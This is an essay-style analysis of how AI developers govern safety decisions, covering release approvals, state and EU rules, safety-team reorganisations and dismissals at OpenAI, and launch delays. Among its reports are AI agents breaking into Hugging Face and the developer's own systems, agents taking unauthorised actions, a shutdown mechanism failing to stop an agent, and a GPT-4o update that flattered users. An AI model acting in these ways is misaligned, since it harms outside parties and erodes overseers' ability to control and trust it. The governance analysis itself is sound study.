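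Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). When Anthropic first described the Trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that provision remained in force after the listing, the Trust's independence depends partly on investors who bought shares for profit.

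### Evaluators say no and the product head says yes

Suppose evaluators conclude that a model's safeguards are too weak, the head of product wants to launch anyway, and the chief executive is undecided.

At OpenAI, the evaluators' reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, whose chair decides when its members disagree. If the group agrees with the evaluators, it recommends more safeguards. The head of product has no formal part in this process but can talk to the chief executive at any time. The framework forbids OpenAI to deploy a highly capable model without sufficient safeguards, so the model should stay unreleased while the chief executive is undecided, which on paper favours the evaluators.

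The chief executive can end the wait by accepting the residual risk, even without the group's agreement. She can also designate someone else to decide, and the framework does not exclude the head of product from that role. It does not give the evaluators a right of appeal to the board. They can report a suspected violation, but a chief executive who considers the advice and rejects it has not obviously violated anything. The board can reverse her decision if it learns of it in time.

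Under Anthropic's 2025 rules, the same chief executive would need the Responsible Scaling Officer to agree. If the officer sided with the evaluators, there would be no joint decision and so no approval, although the rules did not specify what happened if the two executives could not agree. If the officer sided with the head of product, the evaluators would have lost their strongest protection and could only hope that the board or the Trust would object after seeing the reports.

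Microsoft's executive officers decide after receiving a recommendation, which must include an argument that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Meta's unnamed leadership team can approve the model, ask for more testing or demand further safeguards. At Google DeepMind, a governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release, so doubt again makes delay more likely. xAI does not disclose who decides, so the outcome there cannot be predicted from its framework.

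Where it is clear who decides on a release, evaluators who object take their objection to someone with the authority to block it, nearly always an executive who is also responsible for the company's commercial results. Under the rules, the release is delayed by default until someone decides, but it is unclear how long a chief executive could put off the decision as a launch date approaches.

### What outside rules add

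Some outside rules are law, some are voluntary, and the strongest are still proposals. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | What it adds to a release decision |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Law in force; developers may sign the Code to show that they comply | Defined responsibilities for risk, with resources to match |
| California's SB 53 | Law in force since January 2026 | A duty to publish a framework and follow it |
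| New York's RAISE Act | Law passed; takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, with faster reporting of incidents |
| Illinois's audit law | Law passed | Checks by outside auditors |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| California's November 2026 recommendations | Proposal | Emergency shutdown orders and independent monitors |
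| Anthropic's plan for court orders | Proposal | A court's power to block a model |

The safety and security chapter of the EU Code is the most specific about how to organise a company. Developers that sign it agree to assign four responsibilities: overseeing the management of serious risks, owning those risks, supporting and monitoring the people who own them, and assuring the board that the whole system works. They also agree to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, to avoid rewarding excessive risk-taking, and to protect people who raise concerns. The developer still decides whether to release a model, but it must first judge the risk acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

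SB 53 applies its strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Their frameworks must describe how they review risks before deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, and they must follow that process. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is trivial for a company worth $1.3 trillion, though a public lawsuit might hurt more. The law also protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and it requires an anonymous internal channel whose reports go to officers and directors at least every three months. This gives an overruled evaluator in California a route to the board that OpenAI's framework does not provide.

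New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which resembles California's SB 53, dropped that ban. Neither state currently requires an official's approval before a model is released.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the chiefs of six technology companies had signed the White House Accord. The accord could give safety staff two new audiences, an auditor and a committee of directors, but nobody can enforce it in court. The federal government also runs voluntary reviews of some models before release, and may have access to a model for up to 30 days. It reviewed Astra, but NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reported that the White House had not published the terms. It is therefore unclear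 what would happen if officials disliked what they found.

### Proposals for a power to block

*Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a letter that Anthropic sent to California's governor in October. Under Anthropic's proposal, independent evaluators would report dangers to the state's attorney general. If the attorney general saw a near-term risk of catastrophe, they could ask a court for an order against the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. OpenAI's recommendations, sent five days later, supported shutdown controls and auditors inside companies but not court orders.

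Such a power would change the hypothetical dispute above, because the evaluators' findings could go to someone who does not work for the chief executive. It would still be a last resort, since an evaluator who thinks the safeguards are mediocre but sees no sign of a catastrophe would have no grounds for going to court.

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving regulators wider powers. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants companies to assess the risks before training a new model or using it internally, with mandatory tests by the government or licensed outside organisations. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if they judged the risk unacceptable. The law would also require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new, much more capable model in research to improve later models.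 Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait.

California's own recommendations appeared on 18 November in a report that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned. According to Hashim and colleagues, they would give the state authority to issue emergency shutdown orders and to "cap" the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to work on the plan with the legislature from January. Members of Congress have announced a revised FRONTIER ACT and a new SAFE AI Act. None of these proposals was law at the beginning of December.

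In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) explains that OpenAI wants mandatory national rules based on what models can do, and supports state laws until Congress acts. In *Pacing our model development*, the company also asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing, when many of the decisions that affect safety are made. Critics suspect the two companies of favouring rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. That may be part of the motive, but whether a particular rule would work is a separate question.

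### Outside evaluators on the inside

Several of these plans rely on embedded outside evaluators, such as the METR staff at Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to the idea in September 2026.

Embedded evaluators have independent pay but no authority, whereas Boeing's unit members have the government's authority but depend on the company for their pay. The developer admits the evaluators voluntarily, decides what they may see and can withdraw the invitation, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

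Anthropic's letter proposes that developers pay into a state-run fund, which would pay the auditors. A company could then no longer reward a lenient auditor with a larger contract, but it could still offer her a job later, the kind of favour that undermines the risk manager in Landier and colleagues' theory. A law would also have to guarantee access and specify who receives the findings, because an evaluator who can report only to the executives she is evaluating has only an advisory role.

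Rotating evaluators would help keep them from adopting their host company's view of the risks, but a new evaluator needs months to understand how a company trains its models, and the company may release several models in that time.

### Three lines of defence

*Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), by the legal scholar Jonas Schuett, proposes a way to organize all these people. It adapts a model that banks and many other companies use.

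The first line is the researchers and product teams, who create the risk and are responsible for managing it in their daily work. The second line is specialists, such as a risk or safety department, who advise the first line, set standards and challenge its judgements. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two do their jobs. It reports to the board and takes no part in management.

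Engineers who build a faulty training environment are responsible for finding and repairing it. A safety team decides what counts as faulty and examines a sample of environments. An auditor checks whether the safety team examined enough of them and whether anyone ignored its findings, and reports to the directors. Schuett argues that this division of responsibilities could help AI developers find gaps in their coverage of risks and improve their existing practices. It would also give directors information that has not passed through the managers they supervise.

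The proposal combines two of the competing views of safety work by keeping responsibility with the people who build the systems and adding independent oversight further from development. The EU Code's four responsibilities follow much the same pattern. OpenAI's framework has the first two lines, but the only audits it mentions for the third are of security, and it names no internal auditor to examine how leaders decide on releases.

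The harshest criticism of the three lines comes from banking. After the financial crisis, the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that they had given banks a false sense of security and blurred responsibility, and that much of the system had become box-ticking. Each of the three groups could assume that another would catch a problem, as some of the product managers in Smith and colleagues' study did.

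The Commission also complained that risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money. The model offers little help to a bank with this problem, because it divides up tasks without determining whose view prevails when staff disagree. A company can set up all three lines and leave the second and third weak, though it can be argued that a bank that ignores its second line has not really tested the model. There is also little direct evidence that the model reduces harm, as Schuett accepts, and auditing AI is harder than auditing accounts because there are no settled standards for what makes a good safety test.

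### Whether outside rules make an internal "no" hold

The case for outside rules starts with competition. When OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. A chief executive who accepts her evaluators' objection to a release loses ground to every rival whose chief executive overrules such objections. If the same rule binds them all, she loses much less by agreeing. Amodei wants legislation for this reason, and adds that a single careless company could endanger the public even if the others behaved well.

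A legal rule also helps evaluators argue their case inside the company. An evaluator who can point to a legal duty no longer has to persuade the head of product that a danger is likely, only that the company would be breaking the law. Many of the practitioners in Deng and colleagues' review used regulation this way. Leaders can amend a company framework in the week before a launch, but they cannot quietly repeal a statute or the attorneys general's conditions.

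The counterargument is that companies learn to satisfy rules on paper. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no sign that risk fell as a result of a US law that forced banks to appoint risk officers and set up committees. SB 53 is especially vulnerable to this problem because it holds developers to promises they write themselves. A company that promises "sufficient" safeguards after "appropriate" review faces less legal risk than one that names a test and a deadline. METR (2025) has published a template framework, based mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53, that any developer can adapt. METR says it does not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

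Paperwork also takes time. If a team of ten evaluators spends a third of its hours on documents for three jurisdictions, it loses the work of more than three people. If it cannot hire, it will probably run fewer tests, and the documents will describe a less thorough evaluation.

The evidence from banks seems to me stronger against rules that create positions and documents than against rules that let an outsider intervene, because the researchers tested the first kind.

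A developer cannot easily comply with a shutdown order or a block on a release just by producing a document. But officials would need enough expertise to know when to use these powers, and most people with that expertise work for the developers.

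## Reorganisations, resignations and dismissals of safety staff

The rules on releases leave a company free to decide which safety teams it has, who runs them and whom they report to. OpenAI has changed all of this several times since 2023. Its record is also unusually full because so many of its safety staff have left and given their reasons.

Dave Willner, the head of OpenAI's trust and safety division, stepped down in July 2023. By December, OpenAI had stopped looking for a successor and was replacing the division with three teams, according to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023). OpenAI later also had two smaller teams, one of them named after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

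| Team | Its task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on aligning AI more capable than people | OpenAI folded it into research in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | OpenAI divided it among other teams in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's stated mission | OpenAI created it in September 2024 and had moved its staff elsewhere by February 2026 |
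| Preparedness | Assessing models for catastrophic risks | The Financial Times reported its end in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |
| Safety Systems | Making deployed models safe | It came under a vice-president of research and safety in July 2026 |

### Superalignment and Leike's reasons for leaving

Superalignment's two leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI shut the team down within days. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported at the time that Leike gave his reasons publicly. He criticised the company's culture and wrote, as quoted by Lawfare, that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*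 adds that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities and had reached a "breaking point".

None of these complaints is about whom the team reported to. The team lost its arguments over computing power while it was still separate, so its move into research looks more like a result of its weakness than the cause of it. Lawfare concluded that OpenAI had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply into its research.

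Internal politics may explain some of it too, since a team whose leaders have fallen out with the chief executive is in a weak position wherever it sits on the organisation chart. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other directors to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then changed his mind. About 95 per cent of the staff signed a letter demanding Altman's return. Transformer notes that Leike and three other safety-minded employees who left the following spring apparently did not sign it.

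Others left in the same months. By August 2024 the number of people at OpenAI working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16, Fortune reported, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had also resigned. Because the company was growing quickly, their share of the staff fell by much more than half.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage, the senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024 after six years at OpenAI. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree. He left mainly because he wanted to publish more freely. He accepted that a company needs some limits on what its researchers publish, but OpenAI's had become too restrictive for him. The Obsolete Newsletter, which reproduced his farewell message, suggested that OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional business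 also influenced the timing.

According to Brundage's message, the economic research group went to OpenAI's new chief economist, and the other staff went to various teams. Some projects passed to Mission Alignment, which Joshua Achiam was then building. Nobody took over Brundage's own job, which was to advise. He explained that he had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. One commentator took this to mean that they were not listening. He may also simply have finished, since an adviser who doesn't sign off on decisions has little reason to stay once everyone has heard the advice.

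OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had seven employees when the company moved them to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Ropek (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* that OpenAI confirmed the transfers. Achiam became chief futurist and left the company five months later.

Accounts of the team's work disagree, so it is hard to judge what was lost when it closed. Platformer says its job was to promote the company's mission, while OpenAI had described the work as ensuring that its systems were safe and consistently aligned with human values. Seven people promoting a mission could not have replaced Superalignment, a research group with a claim on a fifth of the company's computing power, although The Next Web calls the team Superalignment's successor. The team's closure is therefore weaker evidence of a retreat from safety research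 than the word "successor" suggests.

### Safety moves under research

In 2024 The Information wrote that OpenAI's new structure seemed to place more power over safety directly under Altman. In spring 2026 he told staff that he would no longer directly oversee the safety and security teams, so that he could concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and data centres, according to The Information. Safety reportedly went to Mark Chen, the chief research officer.

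Chen announced the next change in July. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, citing Chen's memo, that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title changed from vice-president of research and head of alignment to vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, replaced him as interim head under Glaese.

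Chen argued that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The interviews with red teamers support this, because those who started late found faults that nobody wanted to hear about. Faster releases make the problem worse. If a separate department needs three weeks to review a finished model, the review is a nuisance to a company that releases a model every six months, but it takes up half the cycle at one that releases every six weeks. Managers there will look for ways around it. A safety researcher who helped to plan the training can raise the same objection when acting on it takes a day's work.

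Nor do the worst failures wait for a launch. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, a few days after Zeff's article appeared. A department with a veto over releases would have had nothing to veto. People who design and monitor the tests had a better chance of preventing it. (The attack came too soon after the reorganisation to count for or against it.)

Critics object that safety staff now report to the people whose work they judge. The Next Web describes this as a loss of structural independence, and therefore of leverage to delay or block a product. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, published by aidatumpoint, traces the reporting line from the safety teams to Glaese and then to Chen, who is responsible for the models those teams assess. Someone in Jain's position who thinks a training run should stop has to persuade the executives who planned it. NASA had a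 similar arrangement at Marshall before the Challenger accident. Because Altman had stepped back, there were now at least two managers between the head of safety systems and the chief executive.

Chen's own reasons, faster training and shorter release cycles, give the critics another argument. A head of safety who reports to the head of research has to fit safety work around that pace, even when they might want to challenge it.

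Chen's argument is about how to build a model, and the critics' is about whether to release it. The critics seem to me to have the stronger argument about release, because OpenAI moved some of the people who measure the danger along with the researchers who make models safer. The Next Web reports that Heidecke's organisation also ran the evaluations for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI could have put the safety researchers under research and left the evaluators outside it.

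However, the reorganisation did not change the written rules for approving a release, and its motive is unknown. Gizmodo's charitable explanation is that a young industry is still working out where safety checks belong in its process. It concedes that there is no direct evidence for the harsher explanation, that OpenAI was cutting procedures to release products faster.

### The dispute over Preparedness

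In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July (summarised in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company described the change as streamlining before its stock market listing.

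OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin added the denial to her article and admitted that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

Neither side disputes that different people now lead the work on each kind of danger within a wider safety organisation. They disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists, which depends partly on what counts as a team. In July, Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness, hired earlier in the year. In its August reply, OpenAI mentioned the leaders for each subject and Jain, to whom they report, but not the head of preparedness.

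Constantin's more substantial objection was that no single team now assessed all the dangers together. A model that is fairly good at both hacking and improving AI systems might be more dangerous than either specialist would conclude from their own tests. OpenAI could answer that Jain and its Safety Advisory Group see all the reports, but a manager hearing from three separate leaders is not a substitute for a team that tests the three kinds of danger together.

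Several leaders have left or been removed from safety and ethics roles at OpenAI since 2024. The company removed Aleksander Madry from a senior safety role in July 2024, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, whose *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* described another change in safety leadership in 2025. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and had reportedly chaired the Safety Advisory Group a year earlier, left in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reports that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, also left after less than a year. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* says she was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist.

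OpenAI's chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy, none of whom worked on safety, also left within about a month. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that OpenAI was removing leaders who had underperformed. The source is anonymous and the explanation is convenient for the company, but the wider turnover makes it harder to claim that OpenAI singled out safety staff.

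### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak and Balesni had worked on keeping a model's chain of thought readable. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and people who read it may notice that the model is planning something it should not. Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

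OpenAI had been looking for the source of a September news story about the design of its Astra model, which reportedly made the model's reasoning harder to see. A Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times reports that security staff asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. A week later, OpenAI called them to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

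The researchers gave their account in an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they leaked the story and say that it damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits for hard-to-monitor designs. They describe three different situations:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR when it helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The letter says that OpenAI was still developing its policies for such an investigation, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
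- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to the letter, and understood that senior people supported the work.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, and it did not. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

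Korbak also wrote on X that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Balesni recalled being told in his exit call that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

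OpenAI's research leaders answered on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns" and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They praised the three researchers' contributions, agreed with their call to keep models monitorable, and said that OpenAI was completing contracts with outside assessors. Later that month the company referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

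Outsiders cannot check either account because OpenAI has not published the investigators' findings, though employers often keep such matters private for ordinary reasons. The researchers themselves may not know everything the investigators found. OpenAI did not dismiss all 394 employees who had signed a petition for a slower pace of AI development, which counts slightly in its favour. But these three were unusually prominent, and an employer can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome, so both accounts could be partly true.

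OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on the team, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In both 2024 and 2026, the disagreement was about when consulting outside experts becomes leaking. The 2026 letter asks OpenAI to define that boundary in writing, which would protect both the company's secrets and its staff. Anthropic's instruction not to share model architectures with METR is one example of such a rule.

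The dismissals may make other employees cautious, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. Wang said she was worried that staff would be too afraid to tell auditors what was going on. Embedded evaluators need employees to tell them which logs are worth reading.

### Robinson's argument about culture

David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, left in autumn 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises his essay. He blames the company's habits more than missing rules. OpenAI practises "iterative deployment", releasing systems and learning from the problems that appear. Robinson thinks a company that fixes problems only after they emerge guarantees that some will happen. He cites the attack on Hugging Face and a later incident in which a shutdown mechanism failed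 to stop an agent.

He also thinks success has made people in Silicon Valley too confident, and that they should learn from nuclear engineers and aviation experts. He admits he might have stayed and fought for a change of thinking, but says the company's speed made this almost impossible.

Hopkins, who studied BP, would probably order the causes differently, since he holds that habits depend on who sets people's goals and decides their promotion. If he is right, telling OpenAI's managers to be humble would change little while they were still promoted for launching models. Vaughan's study of Challenger supports Robinson, because there people followed the rules and still talked themselves into an unsafe launch. Robinson's own examples give some support to both positions. A nuclear plant, for instance, has duplicate safety systems both because cautious engineers wanted them and because regulators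 will not license it without them.

Robinson's argument has to answer a reasonable defence of iterative deployment, which is that laboratory tests miss problems and OpenAI has learned from limited releases, as it did when it gave some employees early access to its model for long tasks. Learning this way works as long as each mistake is small enough to correct, but Robinson fears a mistake that nobody can reverse.

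### What a departure reveals

When a company dissolves a safety team, the work may end or somebody else may take it over. Outsiders can usually find out where the staff went, but seldom whether they still do the same work or have more influence than before. Superalignment's leaders and several of its researchers left the company, which lost at least some of their expertise. All seven members of Mission Alignment stayed at first, but what they worked on afterwards is not public. A team can also lose influence while keeping its name and staff, as Superalignment did before it closed, and companies don't announce when this happens.

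People who leave speak more freely than those who stay, but OpenAI used to limit what they could say. Until May 2024 it required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares are often most of what an employee has earned. In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories gave few details of the recklessness they alleged. Their agreements may have prevented them from saying more, or they may have had little to reveal.

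Someone who leaves may also keep quiet for the sake of safety, a choice the Obsolete Newsletter suggests Brundage faced. Public criticism puts pressure on a company but also discourages careful people from working there, which could do more harm than good if its leaders are still open to persuasion. A polite farewell message is therefore weak evidence that all is well. An angry one can also mislead, because someone who lost an internal argument or a job knows only part of the story and has a reputation to defend.

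OpenAI employees sometimes criticise the company while still working there. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi recalls that Korbak, before his dismissal, posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that it allowed him to say so. Brundage told his colleagues in 2024 that people almost always overestimate the downsides of raising a concern. Korbak's dismissal will have made that advice harder to believe, even if his criticism played no part in the dismissal.

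Counting departures is also misleading without a comparison. The Obsolete Newsletter looked up 29 people who were at OpenAI when they co-wrote four papers with Brundage in 2019 and 2020, and found only five still there in 2024. Many technology companies lose most of their researchers in five years, so this count alone doesn't show that safety staff left at an unusually high rate. A fair test would compare safety staff with other researchers who joined in the same year, but only the company has those figures.

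### Other developers

Microsoft and Meta broke up well-known teams in 2023, before most of the changes at OpenAI. Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The team had already shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. An executive told its members then that there was great pressure from above to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly, and that more of their work would move into the product teams. Microsoft kept a separate office that sets its rules for responsible AI, so it mainly lost the group that helped engineers put those rules into practice.

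In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta was breaking up its responsible AI team and moving most of its members to the generative AI group. Meta said these staff would continue to support responsible development across the company. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments for product changes. Those assessments mostly concerned privacy and harm on its social networks rather than dangerous model capabilities, but the plan shows that a company can reduce its reviewers' influence without closing a team.

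xAI discloses little, so the record there is thin. CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of the company's already small safety team had recently announced their departures, around the time that users of its Grok chatbot were making sexualised images of real people. xAI has not explained who took over their work. It also does not say in its framework who decides on a release, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three had any say in one.

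Google made the same argument two years before Chen. In April 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the company's responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind so that they would be closer to where the models are built. Much less has become public since then about how those teams have fared than about OpenAI's. This could mean that their members are content, that Google keeps its disputes private, or that reporters pay more attention to OpenAI.

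Anthropic has lost safety staff but has not publicly dissolved a major safety team. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in an open letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but he did not name a particular decision. Another researcher resigned later in the year with dire warnings about AI, and KJZZ reports that the Hugging Face attack contributed to that choice. Because the attack was OpenAI's failure, the resignation is stronger evidence of fear about the whole industry than of how Anthropic treats its safety staff.

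Anthropic has also hired safety researchers who left OpenAI. Leike joined in 2024, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led its alignment work, though Schulman left Anthropic within months. When safety researchers move between developers, the field keeps their knowledge even though their former employer loses it. The loss to everyone is greater when they stop working on safety or their new employer will not let them publish.

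## Launches, delays and the resources given to safety work

A safety team's influence is easiest to judge when it disagrees with product teams about a particular model. Outsiders know of only a few such cases at the leading AI developers. Employees leaked most of the cases in which the product teams got their way, while the companies announced most of those in which the safety team did. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often each side prevails, but several are detailed enough to show what safety staff found and what happened next.

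### Two GPT-4o launches

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that some safety staff had felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks because leaders had already set the launch date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. An anonymous member of the Preparedness team said the tests had taken one week. This person thought the team had not skimped on the tests, but said the team had agreed afterwards not to work that way again. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

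Nobody in that account said the tests had found a reason to stop the launch. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that a later analysis had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. But OpenAI's published assessment rated the model's persuasiveness as a medium risk, which the company's rules permitted, so it is unclear whether a slower launch would have ended differently. Because the date was fixed in advance, though, OpenAI would probably have launched the model even if evaluators had run out of time.

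A year later OpenAI published an unusually frank account of a smaller decision that went wrong. In late April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

Before its launch, OpenAI's updated model did well on automated tests and in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on real users. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the problem, and OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not measure it. The company launched the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision, but did not name the person who made it.

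A new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was part of the cause. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, which may also have improved the A/B results that reassured the company. If so, those results came from the same fault that had bothered the testers.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could block a launch, even if nobody could measure them precisely and the A/B results were good. This reduces the advantage that measurable goals have over other goals in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory. But OpenAI didn't say who decides when a tester's unease is serious enough to block a launch.

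### A week's delay for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned chief executive Dario Amodei that the soon-to-be-released Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report. At the time, rivals were preparing their own launches, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion.

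He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released the model slightly late. Amodei called the decision "painful".

The safety team raised the concern, and Amodei made the decision. Anthropic's written policy probably helped, because it already specified what to do if the danger was real: add protection, deliberately weaken the model or postpone the launch. But the test results allowed the launch to go ahead, so the episode shows only that Amodei would accept a delay of about a week, not what he would have done if the tests had gone badly and the fix had taken three months.

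### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face attack

In early 2026, OpenAI seemed to be moving computing power towards its main product. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, who said the company had taken resources from experimental work to improve the models behind ChatGPT. Researchers had to apply to top executives for computing credits, and those who did not work on language models often got too little or none. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that long-term research still accounted for most of the company's computing power. Neither Chen nor the employees said how much of that research concerned safety.

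In the ten weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped or held back several kinds of work.

| When in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | The service that ran code for training, and other work in which models could use tools | The Hugging Face attack | OpenAI restored a more restricted version |
| Late July to August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The same attack | Training resumed after two weeks |
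| 7 August | Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Internal tests of Astra's hacking ability | Some work moved to secure systems and resumed |
| By 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The attack, Astra's test results and signs of misalignment | The run started again on 28 August |
| Late September | Training of its latest models | Further unauthorised actions by agents | OpenAI promised to wait for additional safeguards |
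| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Concerns about unauthorised behaviour | The model stayed inside the company |

No safety team had to win an argument for the July stops. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face had detected an intrusion a week before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. OpenAI had also discovered that agents had compromised its own research systems, so it would have had to shut something down even if nobody there had worried about the public.

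The August restrictions on Astra depended more on evaluators. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after internal tests, the company could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Its framework already set out consequences for the "critical" level, so the evaluators could cite a written rule. The timing may also have helped them, because their finding came less than three weeks after OpenAI discovered the attack.

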